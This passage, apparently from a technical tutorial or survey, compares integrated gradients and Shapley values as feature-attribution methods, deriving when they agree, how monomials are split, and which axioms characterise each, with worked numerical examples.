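To recognise these functions, they use third derivatives. F is such a sum exactly when

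∂³F/∂xᵢ²∂xⱼ = 0 for every pair of different features i and j.

The condition means that the curvature of F in xᵢ depends only on xᵢ. Integrating this curvature twice gives F = f(xᵢ) + xᵢ · q + r, where q and r do not contain xᵢ. Applying the condition to the other features shows that q is multilinear and that r satisfies the same condition with one fewer feature, so we can repeat the argument for r until no features are left.

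Every quadratic function passes this test, because all its third derivatives are zero. Its squared terms are additively separable and its cross terms are multilinear. The two methods split (x₁ + x₂)³ differently for the input (5, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), but they agree on (x₁ + x₂)². Its corner values are 0, 25, 1 and 36, so the Shapley value of feature 1 is (25 + 35)/2 = 30, which leaves 6 for feature 2. Each partial derivative is 12t along the line from the baseline to the input, with an average of 6, so IG also gives 5 · 6 = 30 and 1 · 6 = 6.

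The gradient of a quadratic function changes at a constant rate along a straight line, so its average is its value at the midpoint. One gradient, taken halfway between the baseline and the input, therefore gives the exact Shapley values of all n features. This also holds for text, because g is quadratic in the token dials zᵢ if F is quadratic in the embedding coordinates.

### Other paths through the cube

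For multilinear functions, we can use the values at the corners to calculate the integral along other paths besides the diagonal. Sun and Sundararajan show that the integral along any path from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1) is a weighted average of marginal contributions over the n! orders, as long as no coordinate decreases along the path.

The proof of Owen's formula by random arrival times also works for other paths. Let the path be zⱼ = γⱼ(t), where each γⱼ rises from 0 to 1, and let γⱼ(t) be the probability that feature j has arrived by time t. Integrating the gradient along the path again gives feature i's expected marginal contribution when it arrives, so the path affects the result only through the probability of each arrival order.

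In the spending example, the path (t², t, t) makes a arrive first with probability 1/6, second with probability 1/3 and last with probability 1/2. The two ways of arriving second, after p or after c, are equally likely. The attribution of a is therefore

1/6 · 1 + 1/6 · 12 + 1/6 · 1.5 + 1/2 · 18 = 11.42.

Integrating the gradient along the curve also gives 11.42. The price gets 60.04 and the exchange rate 14.54, so the total is still 86.

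Theorem 3.2 of Sun and Sundararajan applies not only to path methods but to any rule that divides F(x) − F(x') completely among the features and satisfies three axioms. Additivity requires the attributions for a sum of functions to equal the sums of the attributions for each function. The dummy axiom requires a feature to get zero if F does not depend on it between the baseline and the input. Conditional nonnegativity requires that a feature whose value rises never gets a negative attribution if F is nondecreasing in that feature. On multilinear functions, every such rule is a weighted average over orders.

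The proof counts the free numbers in an attribution rule and in the weights on the feature orders. Under these axioms, a rule for multilinear functions depends only on how it divides the change in each product of features. A product of k features leaves k − 1 free numbers, because the shares must add up to the total change. With three features, each of the three pairs has one free number and the triple product has two, for a total of five. The six orders of the features also have five free weights, because the weights must add up to 1.

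With more features, different weights on the orders can give the same attributions, so the proof uses the total weight of the orders in which a given feature joins a given subset. With these totals, both sides have n2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2ⁿ + 1 free numbers when all n features change. Different sets of totals always give different attributions, so each rule corresponds to exactly one set.

The weights must also be nonnegative. If a rule put negative weight on feature i joining the subset S, we could choose a multilinear function in which i adds 1 when it joins S and nothing when it joins any other subset. The rule would then give i a negative attribution even though the function never decreases in i, violating conditional nonnegativity.

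### Why the axioms leave one method

The axioms so far allow a rule to weight the orders in any way, and even to use different weights for different pairs of inputs. Two more axioms remove this freedom.

Affine scale invariance requires the attributions to stay the same when we change a feature's unit and zero point, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Such changes can turn any pair of inputs that differ in every feature into (0, …, 0) and (1, …, 1), and they keep a multilinear function multilinear, so the weights must be the same for every such pair. For methods that follow a path, the axiom means that the path must have the same shape for every input and baseline (*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, 2023).

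This argument needs a negative scale factor for any feature that falls from baseline to input, but Sun and Sundararajan state the axiom only for positive factors. Their axioms would therefore still allow a rule that averages over only those orders in which all rising features come before all falling ones. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* allows any nonzero factor, so the argument also covers falling features.

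The other axiom is anonymity, which requires that relabelling the features does not change their attributions. All n! orders must then have the same weight, which gives the Shapley value. IG satisfies the same axioms for every smooth function, so it must equal the Shapley value on multilinear functions. This is a second proof that the two methods agree, and it doesn't require calculating any integrals.

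For functions in general, more than one method satisfies these axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi characterise the Shapley value by adding demand monotonicity, under which raising a feature never lowers its attribution if F is nondecreasing in that feature. They characterise IG by adding proportionality instead, which requires attributions to be proportional to the inputs when the baseline is zero and F depends only on the sum of the features. On sums of a multilinear and an additively separable function, the two methods coincide and have both properties. For (x₁ + x₂)², for example, the attributions 30 and 6 are in the same ratio as the inputs 5 and 1.

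### Computing the values of a product

A product of n features has 2ⁿ corner values, but Sun and Sundararajan calculate one feature's attribution in a number of steps proportional to n². When feature i joins a subset S, the product changes by (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) times the values of the other features, taken from x for the members of S and from x' for the rest. All subsets of size k have the same Shapley weight, so we need only the sum Xₖ of these products over all subsets of size k.

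We build the sums by adding the other features one at a time, starting with X₀ = 1. When we add feature j, each subset of size k either contains j or does not, so

new Xₖ = xⱼ · Xₖ₋₁ + x'ⱼ · Xₖ.

To compute the attribution of a, we use the other factors, p and c. After adding p, X₀ = 1 and X₁ = 12. After adding c, X₀ = 1, X₁ = 1.5 + 12 = 13.5 and X₂ = 1.5 · 12 = 18. Applying the weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 and multiplying by the change in a, which is 1, gives 8.58 again. For a multilinear function with N terms, we run the algorithm once per term. The work then grows as n²N, so the method is practical only if N is small.

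Repeating the algorithm for every feature takes about n³ steps. In *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025) obtain all n values in about n² steps for a related game in which an absent factor equals 1. For each feature i, they use stored sums for the features before i and a weighted summary of the features after i. They update both one feature at a time, so each attribution needs only about n more steps. The same recursion works when absent factors take baseline values.

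Another method uses the diagonal integral directly. For a multilinear function of n features, the derivative along the diagonal is a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a weighted sum of function values at specially chosen points, integrates such a polynomial exactly with n/2 points, rounded up. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for products and sums of products. The spending example needs two equally weighted points, t ≈ 0.211 and t ≈ 0.789. The derivative for a is 3.676 at the first point and 13.491 at the second, which gives an average of 8.583.

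The rule works for every multilinear network. One gradient gives the derivatives for all features, so 50 gradients give the exact Shapley values of a multilinear network with 100 features. The rule doesn't make large voting games easy, because evaluating M is the hard part there. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors* adds that most of the quadrature points are irrational, so in practice the results are exact only up to rounding.

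### The choice of features

Even when the two methods agree, their attributions depend on which quantities we treat as features. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser who pays for clicks on search results and on other websites.

| | Search: cost per click | Search: clicks | Other sites: cost per click | Other sites: clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $1 | 100 | $0.01 | 100 |
| After | $2 | 100 | $0.02 | 10,000 |

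Total spending rises by $299, from $101 to $400. With the four quantities in the table as features, both methods attribute $150.50 of this to the two costs per click and $148.50 to the clicks. If we instead use only the total number of clicks and the overall cost per click, spending is again a product, and the methods agree. But the overall cost per click falls from 50.5 cents to about 4 cents, because most clicks now come from the cheaper sites. Both methods therefore attribute about −$2,397 to the overall cost per click and about $2,696 to the number of clicks. Sun and Sundararajan prefer the more detailed calculation, since both costs per click doubled.

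Whether the methods agree can also depend on the choice of features. *QuadraSHAP* includes an experiment on a Cox model (a standard model of survival times) with 396,065 features. The model's relative hazard, a patient's risk compared with a reference level, is a product of factors exp(βⱼxⱼ), one for each feature. Exact quadrature needs 198,033 points and takes 311 seconds per explanation. With an allowed error of one in a million, 41 to 53 points are enough, and each explanation takes 0.36 seconds.

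These are Shapley values, but IG applied to the original features generally gives different numbers. *QuadraSHAP* moves each factor in a straight line from its baseline to its final value, whereas IG does this with the feature xⱼ inside the exponential. For F = 2^(x₁ + x₂), with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), the factors 2^x₁ and 2^x₂ rise from 1 to 2 and from 1 to 8, so F rises by 15. The Shapley values are 4.5 and 10.5, and IG gives the same values if its features are the two factors. If its features are x₁ and x₂, IG gives 3.75 and 11.25, because F is multilinear in the factors but not in the exponents.

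## A squared feature times another, where they disagree

A square plot of land with side x₁ and price x₂ per unit of area is worth F = x₁²x₂. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), its value rises from 0 to 1. F multiplies the square of one feature by another, so it is not the sum of a multilinear function and an additively separable one. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value divide the rise differently.

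Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The function is 0 if either feature is at its baseline and 1 if both are at their input values. Whichever feature is switched to its input value second therefore gets the whole 1, and each feature is second in half of the orderings, so each Shapley value is 1/2. For IG, the partial derivatives are 2x₁x₂ and x₁². Along the line from the baseline to the input they equal 2t² and t², which average to 2/3 and 1/3. These averages are the IG attributions because each feature changes by 1.

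We can see where the thirds come from by treating the plot's length and width as separate features. The value is then the product of length, width and price, so the methods agree and each feature gets 1/3. Length and width stay equal along the diagonal, so the plot goes through the same squares as before. By the chain rule, the IG of the side is the IG of the length plus the IG of the width, which is 2/3. Shapley values do not add up this way. When the side is a single feature, length and width switch from 0 to 1 together, so the side and the price get 1/2 each.

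### Splitting a monomial

A monomial is a constant times a product of powers, such as 3x₁²x₂. Let F be a monomial with exponents m₁, …, mₙ, let m be their sum, and let the baseline be zero. At the point tx, the derivative in xᵢ is mᵢt^(m−1) · F(x)/xᵢ. Multiplying by xᵢ and integrating over t gives

IGᵢ = mᵢF(x) ∫₀¹ t^(m−1) dt = (mᵢ/m) · F(x).

IG therefore splits a monomial in proportion to its exponents. The Shapley value gives F(x)/k to each of the k features with positive exponents. The monomial is zero until all k are present, so the last of them to arrive gets all of F(x), and each is equally likely to be last. The two rules agree only if the k exponents are equal.

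In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) derive both rules and compare them on x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with both inputs equal to 2. IG gives 100/101 of the output to the first feature, while the Shapley value gives half to each. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the IG split much more equitable because it reflects how the function works. But setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, whatever the exponents. An equal split makes sense if we want to know which features the output needs, and a split by exponents makes sense if we want to know how strongly the output responds to each feature along the path from the baseline.

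Both methods are linear in F, so we can apply the rules to a polynomial term by term. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1), this gives the attributions we found earlier.

| Term | Value | IG, feature 1 | IG, feature 2 | Shapley, feature 1 | Shapley, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁³ | 125 | 125 | 0 | 125 | 0 |
| 3x₁²x₂ | 75 | 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 3x₁x₂² | 15 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| x₂³ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
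| Total | 216 | 180 | 36 | 170 | 46 |

Compared with the Shapley value, IG gives feature 1 an extra 12.5 from the second term and 2.5 less from the third, a net difference of 10.

If the baseline is not zero, we write F in powers of the changes dᵢ = xᵢ − x'ᵢ and apply the same rules. Suppose the side and the price of the plot both rise from 1 to 2. The value rises by 7, and in terms of the changes it is

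(1 + d₁)²(1 + d₂) = 1 + 2d₁ + d₂ + d₁² + 2d₁d₂ + d₁²d₂.

The methods disagree only on the last term. IG gives the side 4.67 and the Shapley value gives it 4.5. The gap is again 1/6, but the total is now 7.

For functions that are not polynomials, the expansion is a Taylor series around the baseline. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) describe fourteen methods by how each divides the terms of this series, and they obtain the same two rules for IG and the Shapley value. They also prove that the coefficient of a set of features in M, called its Möbius coefficient, is the sum of all Taylor terms that contain exactly those features. In the cube, 75 and 15 add up to 90, the coefficient of z₁z₂ in M. The Shapley value halves this 90 whichever powers it came from.

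Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful attribution. A feature should receive all of its independent effect, a joint effect should go only to the features involved, and those features together should receive all of it. IG and the Shapley value both satisfy all three, so we can't use these principles to choose between them.

This works only if the series converges at the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn assume that it does for every analytic function, but a sigmoid's series around zero converges only for arguments between −π and π. Their result that the monomial rule uniquely determines IG has the same limitation. It requires the attributions of the Taylor polynomials to converge to those of F, which can't happen if the polynomials diverge at the input.

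### The gap for small changes

We can also use the monomial rules to find how far apart the two methods are on a smooth network when the input is close to the baseline. Let Fᵢᵢⱼ be the third derivative of F, taken twice in xᵢ and once in xⱼ. The methods agree on every quadratic function, so they agree on the first- and second-order terms of the Taylor series. They also agree on the third-order terms dᵢ³ and dᵢdⱼdₖ.

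This leaves the third-order terms with one squared feature. The series contains ½Fᵢᵢⱼdᵢ²dⱼ, of which IG gives feature i two thirds and the Shapley value gives it half. The difference is a sixth of the term, or (1/12)Fᵢᵢⱼdᵢ²dⱼ. The series also contains ½Fᵢⱼⱼdᵢdⱼ², of which IG gives feature i one third, a sixth less than the Shapley value does. Adding these differences over all other features j gives

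IGᵢ − φᵢ ≈ (1/12) Σⱼ dᵢdⱼ(dᵢFᵢᵢⱼ − dⱼFᵢⱼⱼ).

For x₁²x₂, F₁₁₂ = 2 and F₁₂₂ = 0, so the gap for feature 1 is 2/12 = 1/6. For the cube of the sum, every third derivative is 6, so the gap is 5 · 1 · (5 · 6 − 1 · 6)/12 = 10. Both results are exact because these functions have no terms above third order.

Exchanging i and j reverses the sign of each term in the sum, so each term adds to one feature's gap the same amount it subtracts from the other's. Halving all the changes dᵢ divides the gap by about eight but typically only halves the attributions, so the relative disagreement shrinks quickly as the input approaches the baseline.

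For larger changes, the best place to evaluate the third derivatives is halfway between baseline and input. Exchanging x and x' reverses the sign of every attribution under both methods, so it also reverses the sign of the gap between them. Fourth-order terms around the midpoint would keep their sign, so they cannot contribute, and the error is of fifth order.

For x₁³x₂, the formula's accuracy depends on where its derivatives are evaluated. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), x₁'s attribution is 3/4 under integrated gradients and 1/2 under Shapley, so the true gap is 1/4. Since F₁₁₂ = 6x₁ and F₁₂₂ = 0, the formula gives 0 at the baseline, 1/2 at the input and exactly 1/4 at the midpoint.

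We can test the approximation on a single sigmoid unit, F = 1/(1 + exp(−x₁ − x₂)), with a zero baseline. The table lists feature 1's attributions and the gap estimated from the midpoint.

| Input | IG | Shapley | Gap | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.2117 | 0.2131 | −0.0014 | −0.0014 |
| (2, 1) | 0.3017 | 0.3012 | 0.0006 | 0.0026 |
| (4, 2) | 0.3317 | 0.2994 | 0.0323 | 0.0439 |

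The estimate is good for the first input but more than four times too large for the second. The sigmoid's third derivative changes from negative to positive when x₁ + x₂ is about 1.3. On the way to (2, 1), x₁ + x₂ rises from 0 to 3, so effects of opposite sign largely cancel. The estimate doesn't account for this cancellation because it uses only the derivative at the midpoint.

### Agreement for every input and baseline

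Sun and Sundararajan compare two triangles to prove that the only smooth functions for which integrated gradients equals the Shapley value for every pair of inputs are sums of a multilinear function and an additively separable function.

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, both increase from the baseline to the input. With x₁ drawn to the right and x₂ drawn upwards, the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a rectangle, and the line between them divides it into triangle A above and triangle B below. Let ∂₁₂F be the second derivative ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂, which measures how the slope in one feature changes with the other.

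If feature 1 changes first, its contribution is the integral of ∂F/∂x₁ along the bottom edge. IG₁ is the integral of the same derivative along the diagonal. For any given x₁, the derivative on the diagonal differs from the one on the bottom edge by the integral of ∂₁₂F over the vertical segment between them. Together these segments fill B, so

IG₁ = v({1}) − v(∅) + ∫_B ∂₁₂F.

In the same way, IG₂ is v({2}) − v(∅) plus the integral over A. IG thus gives each feature the effect it has alone, plus the part of the joint effect that lies in its triangle. The Shapley value also gives each feature its effect alone, but it divides the joint effect equally. Therefore

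IG₁ − φ₁ = ½(∫_B ∂₁₂F − ∫_A ∂₁₂F).

For x₁²x₂, ∂₁₂F = 2x₁, which integrates to 2/3 over B and 1/3 over A. Half the difference, 1/6, is the gap between IG and the Shapley value for each feature. For the cube (x₁ + x₂)³, ∂₁₂F = 6(x₁ + x₂), which integrates to 55 over B and 35 over A in the 5 × 1 rectangle. Adding these to the features' separate effects, 125 and 1, gives IG values of 180 and 36.

Suppose the methods agree for every pair of inputs, so that A and B have equal integrals in every rectangle. Cut a rectangle into four equal quarters. Its diagonal consists of the diagonals of the lower-left and upper-right quarters, so A and B have equal integrals within these two quarters. The rest of A is the upper-left quarter and the rest of B is the lower-right quarter, so these two quarters also have equal integrals.

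It follows that the integral of ∂₁₂F over any box stays the same if we shift the box right by its width and down by its height. If a point q lies to the right of and below a point p, we can choose an arbitrarily small box at p that lands exactly at q after repeated shifts. The average of ∂₁₂F is the same over the first and last boxes. If ∂₁₂F is continuous, these averages approach its values at p and q as the boxes shrink, so the two values are equal.

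If q lies above and to the right of p, the shifts cannot connect them directly. But we can choose a third point below and to the right of both, and ∂₁₂F has the same value there as at p and at q. The published proof leaves out this step, although it compares two points in this position.

So ∂₁₂F is a constant c. Then F − cx₁x₂ has zero mixed derivative, so it is the sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂.

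With more than two features, we change only features i and j and keep the others fixed. Both methods attribute zero to the fixed features, so the argument for two features applies, and ∂ᵢⱼF cannot depend on xᵢ or xⱼ. So Fᵢᵢⱼ and Fᵢⱼⱼ are zero for every pair, which is the third-derivative test for whether F is the sum of a multilinear function and an additively separable one.

If F has continuous third derivatives, the gap formula gives a shorter proof. The gap must be zero for all small changes, and the terms with dᵢ²dⱼ and dᵢdⱼ² can cancel for every choice of changes only if the third derivatives in them are all zero.

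The triangle proof needs only continuous mixed second derivatives, but a network with ReLUs doesn't have these at its kinks. We can extend the result to such networks by averaging F over small random shifts of its input, drawn from a smooth distribution. If the methods agree on F wherever IG is defined, they also agree on this average. The average is smooth, so it must have the required form. As the shifts shrink, the average approaches F, so F has this form too.

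The proof compares rectangles in different places, so it requires agreement for every baseline as well as every input. With the baseline fixed at zero, the methods also agree on x₁²x₂² for every input, because its exponents are equal. But if we move the baseline to (1, 1), the two methods' attributions to each feature differ by 2/3 at the input (2, 3).

### Changing the coordinates of a feature

Suppose the model takes the area of the plot, u = x₁², instead of its side. The value is now F = u · x₂, which is multilinear, so both methods give 1/2 to each feature. The Shapley values are unchanged because the corners still describe the same plots at the same prices, but the IG attributions were 2/3 and 1/3 before.

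IG changes because a straight line in one set of coordinates can be a curve in another. If the area grows at a constant rate, u = t, then the side is x₁ = √t. In the original coordinates, the path is (√t, t) instead of (t, t). The attribution of the side along this curve is

∫₀¹ 2x₁x₂ · (dx₁/dt) dt = ∫₀¹ 2√t · t · 1/(2√t) dt = ∫₀¹ t dt = 1/2.

More generally, if u = x₁^p for any positive p, F becomes u^(2/p) · x₂, and the exponent rule gives the first feature a share of 2/(2 + p). This is 4/5 for p = ½ and 1/3 for p = 4, and other choices of p give every other share between 0 and 1. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, using u = x₁¹⁰⁰ as the feature reduces its IG share from 100/101 to 1/2. So the exponents that make IG's split look fair depend partly on how we encode the feature.

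An affine change, such as measuring the side in feet instead of metres or from a different zero point, affects neither method, because straight lines stay straight. The Shapley value is also unaffected by any other order-preserving change of a feature, a property that Sun and Sundararajan credit to Sprumont and Wang. The statement that the methods agree on a multilinear network therefore refers to a network that is multilinear in the coordinates in which IG's path is straight.

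For some functions, recoding each feature separately cannot make the methods agree for every pair of inputs. When we replace x₁ with u(x₁) and x₂ with w(x₂), the methods agree for every pair only if F becomes a constant times u · w, plus a function of u and a function of w. Differentiating in x₁ and x₂ shows that ∂₁₂F must then be a function of x₁ times a function of x₂. This condition holds for x₁²x₂, where ∂₁₂F is 2x₁, but fails for (x₁ + x₂)³, where it is 6(x₁ + x₂).

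The Shapley value depends on the choice of features in a different way, as the land example shows.

| Features besides the price | IG share of the plot's size | Shapley share of the plot's size |
|---|---|---|
| Length and width | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Side | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Area | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Merging length and width into a single side changes the Shapley value but not IG. Replacing the side by the area changes only IG. Anyone arguing for either method therefore has to say which of these changes should not affect the attributions.

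### Proportionality and demand monotonicity

Of the two methods, only IG satisfies proportionality and only the Shapley value satisfies demand monotonicity. IG satisfies proportionality because a function of the features' sum has equal partial derivatives, so with a zero baseline IG multiplies each xᵢ by the same average derivative.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* explains the axiom with investors. If the return depends only on the total amount invested, each investor should receive a share in proportion to the investment. This is less convincing if the investors contribute different kinds of things, and the paper concedes that the axiom at first seems better suited to sharing costs than to explaining networks. Few networks depend only on the plain sum of their inputs. But if changing a feature's units must not change its attribution, the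 axiom also covers functions of a weighted sum, such as the output of any single neuron.

Combined with linearity, proportionality even determines the split of x₁²x₂, which does not depend on a sum at all. We can write

6x₁²x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)³ − (x₁ − x₂)³ − 2x₂³.

At the input (2, 1), the first cube is 27, which proportionality divides into 18 for feature 1 and 9 for feature 2. The second cube is 1, with shares of 2 and −1, because x₂ enters with a minus sign. The last term, 2x₂³, is 2 and goes entirely to feature 2. Feature 1 therefore gets (18 − 2)/6 = 8/3 and feature 2 gets (9 + 1 − 2)/6 = 4/3. As in IG, these are two thirds and one third of the output of 4. Rescaling x₁ gives the same shares at (1, 1).

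The paper also characterises IG by symmetric monotonicity, an axiom that doesn't refer to sums. If the slope of F in feature i is nowhere larger than its slope in feature j, then i's attribution per unit of change can't exceed j's. The full axiom also compares slopes across two functions. In the cube of the sum, both slopes are equal everywhere, so both features should get the same amount per unit. IG gives each feature 36 per unit, while the Shapley value gives feature 1 34 per unit and feature 2 46.

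To see the case for demand monotonicity, suppose a loan model never lowers an applicant's score when income rises. If two applicants differ only in income, it would be odd to give income less credit for the one who earns more. This can't happen with the Shapley value, because it averages the marginal contributions F(…, xᵢ, …) − F(…, x'ᵢ, …), and raising xᵢ never lowers any of them.

IG can violate this axiom. Let F = x₁(2 − x₁)x₂ on the unit square, with a zero baseline. F never decreases in x₁, but its growth slows as x₁ approaches 1. Since F = 2x₁x₂ − x₁²x₂, when x₂ = 1 the monomial rules give feature 1 an IG of x₁ − (2/3)x₁² and a Shapley value of x₁ − ½x₁².

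| Input | F | IG, feature 1 | Shapley, feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 1) | 0.9375 | 0.375 | 0.469 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.333 | 0.5 |

Raising the input's x₁ from 0.75 to 1 increases the output but lowers feature 1's IG. The larger the input's x₁, the smaller x₂ is when the line reaches any given value of x₁. F responds most to the early growth in x₁, and that growth has less effect because x₂ is smaller while it happens.

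For some functions, demand monotonicity gives no reason to prefer the equal split over IG. Sun and Sundararajan report Redekop's observation that IG's counterpart in cost sharing also satisfies the axiom if marginal costs are increasing. This covers x₁²x₂, where the IG of feature 1 is (2/3)x₁²x₂ and rises with x₁.

Sundararajan and Najmi note that IG needs a well-defined gradient, so unlike the baseline Shapley value, it does not apply to models such as ensembles of decision trees.

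*Four Axiomatic Characterizations* reports that earlier proofs that IG is unique, including Sundararajan and Najmi's, drew criticism because results about cost sharing don't carry over directly to neural networks. It gives a new proof that only IG satisfies all of proportionality, linearity, affine scale invariance, the sum property and the rule that attributions can't be negative when F is nondecreasing.

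No method can satisfy proportionality, demand monotonicity and the axioms that IG and the Shapley value share, as x₁(2 − x₁)x₂ shows. Proportionality and the shared axioms determine the attributions of x₁²x₂, as above, and also those of x₁x₂, because 2x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂². Since x₁(2 − x₁)x₂ = 2x₁x₂ − x₁²x₂, any such method must give feature 1 the IG values in the table, which fall from 0.375 to 0.333 and violate demand monotonicity.

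## Agreement at one input for functions that are not multilinear

Contrary to a common claim, integrated gradients can equal the Shapley values even if the network is not multilinear. The smooth functions for which the two methods agree at every input and every baseline are the sums of a multilinear function and additively separable terms. In practice, we usually fix one baseline, such as a black image, and explain many inputs, or we explain a single input. The methods agree for more functions in these cases.

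The wording of the theorem may have encouraged the claim. Sun and Sundararajan state the theorem for methods that agree "for some cost function f", but do not say for which inputs. They mention only in a footnote that the proof relies on attributions between any two points.

Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, show that integrated gradients equals the Shapley value for sums of one-feature functions and products of two features. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, even for agreement at every input and baseline, since x₁x₂x₃ doesn't meet it and the two methods still agree.

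### One baseline and every input

Fix the baseline x' and suppose that F has a convergent power series in the displacements dᵢ = xᵢ − x'ᵢ. Deng and colleagues prove the monomial rules for both methods. These rules determine for which such functions the two methods agree at every input where the series converges. The derivation below is a calculation from those rules, not a theorem from the literature.

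If a term of the series has k positive exponents that add up to m, each feature i in that term gets a share of mᵢ/m under IG and 1/k under Shapley. The gap IGᵢ − φᵢ is therefore also a power series, made up of the terms of F that contain feature i, each multiplied by mᵢ/m − 1/k.

If the gap is zero for all inputs near the baseline, every coefficient of this series must be zero. Each term of F must then have mᵢ/m = 1/k for all of its features, so its positive exponents are all equal. Conversely, both methods split any such term equally among its features.

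A term with equal exponents is a power of a product, as in d₁²d₂² = (d₁d₂)². Collecting the terms that contain the same set of features S gives

F(x) = F(x') + Σ f_S(∏ dᵢ),

where the sum runs over the nonempty sets S, the product runs over the features in S, and each f_S is a function of one variable. The sets with one feature give the additively separable part, and the linear terms of the other f_S give the multilinear part. With a zero baseline, the class also contains (x₁x₂)², exp(x₁x₂) and a sigmoid of x₁x₂x₃. The square of x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ belongs to it too, but the cube does not, because it contains 3x₁²x₂²x₃x₄.

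We can check the agreement directly. Let F = f(P), where P is the product of k displacements. At every corner of the cube except the last, some displacement is zero, so the output is f(0). The Shapley value of each feature is then (f(P) − f(0))/k. On the line from the baseline to the input the product is t^k · P, which gives

IGᵢ = ∫₀¹ f'(t^k P) · t^(k−1) P dt = (f(P) − f(0))/k.

At the input (2, 0.5), the product x₁x₂ is 1, so exp(x₁x₂) rises by e − 1 ≈ 1.718. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give each feature half of this increase, about 0.859.

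*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) works through the function x₁ + x₁x₂², which is not multilinear, with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value disagree wherever both features are nonzero, because the exponents in x₁x₂² are unequal.

Using a power series shortens the derivation, but continuous first derivatives are enough for nearly the same result. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn split any function into synergies, one for each set of features. The synergy of a set depends only on the features in it and is zero if any of them is at its baseline. For a + bx₁² + c sin x₂ + dx₁x₂² with a zero baseline, the synergies are the four terms. If the methods agree on F at every input, they also agree on each synergy. We can see this by moving two features away from the baseline, then three, and so on.

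Let G be the synergy of k features. The Shapley value gives each of them G/k, so IG must do the same at every input, including the points between x' and x. Replacing d by s · d in this equality and differentiating with respect to s shows that dᵢ · ∂G/∂dᵢ has the same value for all k features. Equal small percentage increases in any two displacements therefore have the same effect on G, so raising one and lowering the other by the same small percentage leaves G unchanged. This means G depends only on the product of the displacements, as long as none of them changes sign. Without a power series, f_S could be a different function for each combination of signs. This doesn't matter for images with a black baseline, because no pixel is darker than black.

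Moving the baseline away from zero takes (x₁x₂)² out of the class. Replacing a black baseline with a white one can therefore make integrated gradients and the Shapley value differ on the same network where they agreed exactly before.

### One input and one baseline

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree at a given input and baseline when IGᵢ = φᵢ for all n features. Both sets of attributions add up to F(x) − F(x'), so if n − 1 of these equations hold, the last one does too. With two features, agreement therefore only requires IG₁ = φ₁.

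We can make almost any function satisfy a single equation by adjusting one coefficient. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1) with a zero baseline, IG gives feature 1 ten more than the Shapley value does. For x₁²x₂ at the same input, the gap is 25/6. Subtracting 2.4 times this term from the cube removes the gap:

| Function at (5, 1) | IG | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| (x₁ + x₂)³ | 180 and 36 | 170 and 46 |
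| 2.4x₁²x₂ | 40 and 20 | 30 and 30 |
| (x₁ + x₂)³ − 2.4x₁²x₂ | 140 and 16 | 140 and 16 |

Instead of adjusting the function, we can look for inputs where a given function happens to give agreement. For the single sigmoid unit 1/(1 + exp(−x₁ − x₂)), the gap is negative at (1, 0.5) and positive at (2, 1), so it is zero somewhere between these two inputs. Writing σ for the sigmoid and (2a, a) for the input, the condition is

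σ(3a) − ½ = 3[σ(2a) − σ(a)].

The positive solution is a = 2 ln((1 + √5)/2) ≈ 0.962. At the input (1.925, 0.962), both methods attribute 0.298 to feature 1 and 0.149 to feature 2. The sigmoid unit is in neither of the classes above, and nothing about this input suggests that the methods should agree there.

With n features, an input has n coordinates and agreement imposes n − 1 equations, so the inputs where the methods agree typically form curves. For (x₁ + … + xₙ)³ with a zero baseline, we can find them exactly. Let s be the sum of the inputs and q the sum of their squares. The third-derivative formula for the gap, which is exact for cubic functions, gives

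IGᵢ − φᵢ = ½xᵢ(xᵢs − q).

If this is zero for every feature, each nonzero xᵢ must equal q/s, so the methods agree exactly when all the nonzero features have the same value. An input of zeros and ones always meets this condition, but an input of randomly drawn real values almost never does.

### Products with the same function in every factor

Hama and colleagues give a condition that guarantees agreement for one input and baseline, and it is easy to check on the interpolated network g. Their Theorem 1 concerns products in which the same function h is applied to each variable:

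g(z) = ∏ h(zⱼ), with the product over a set u of k features.

If h is differentiable, the integrated gradients of g equal its Shapley values. The proof first computes the Shapley values. Features outside u don't affect g, so they get zero. The features in u all play the same role, so they share the total change, h(1)^k − h(0)^k, equally, and each gets [h(1)^k − h(0)^k]/k.

On the diagonal, the partial derivative with respect to any feature in u is h'(t)h(t)^(k−1). IG integrates this from 0 to 1, and because it is the derivative of h(t)^k/k, the result is again [h(1)^k − h(0)^k]/k. For features outside u, the partial derivative is zero.

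Both methods are additive, so they also agree on any sum of such products, even if each product has its own set of features and its own h (Corollary 1). Hama and colleagues write the sum without coefficients, but both methods are linear, so we can multiply each product by any constant. The function −z₁z₂, for example, needs a coefficient of −1 because h(z₁)h(z₂) is never negative when z₁ = z₂. Hama and colleagues had not seen this result in the earlier literature, including Owen's 1972 article.

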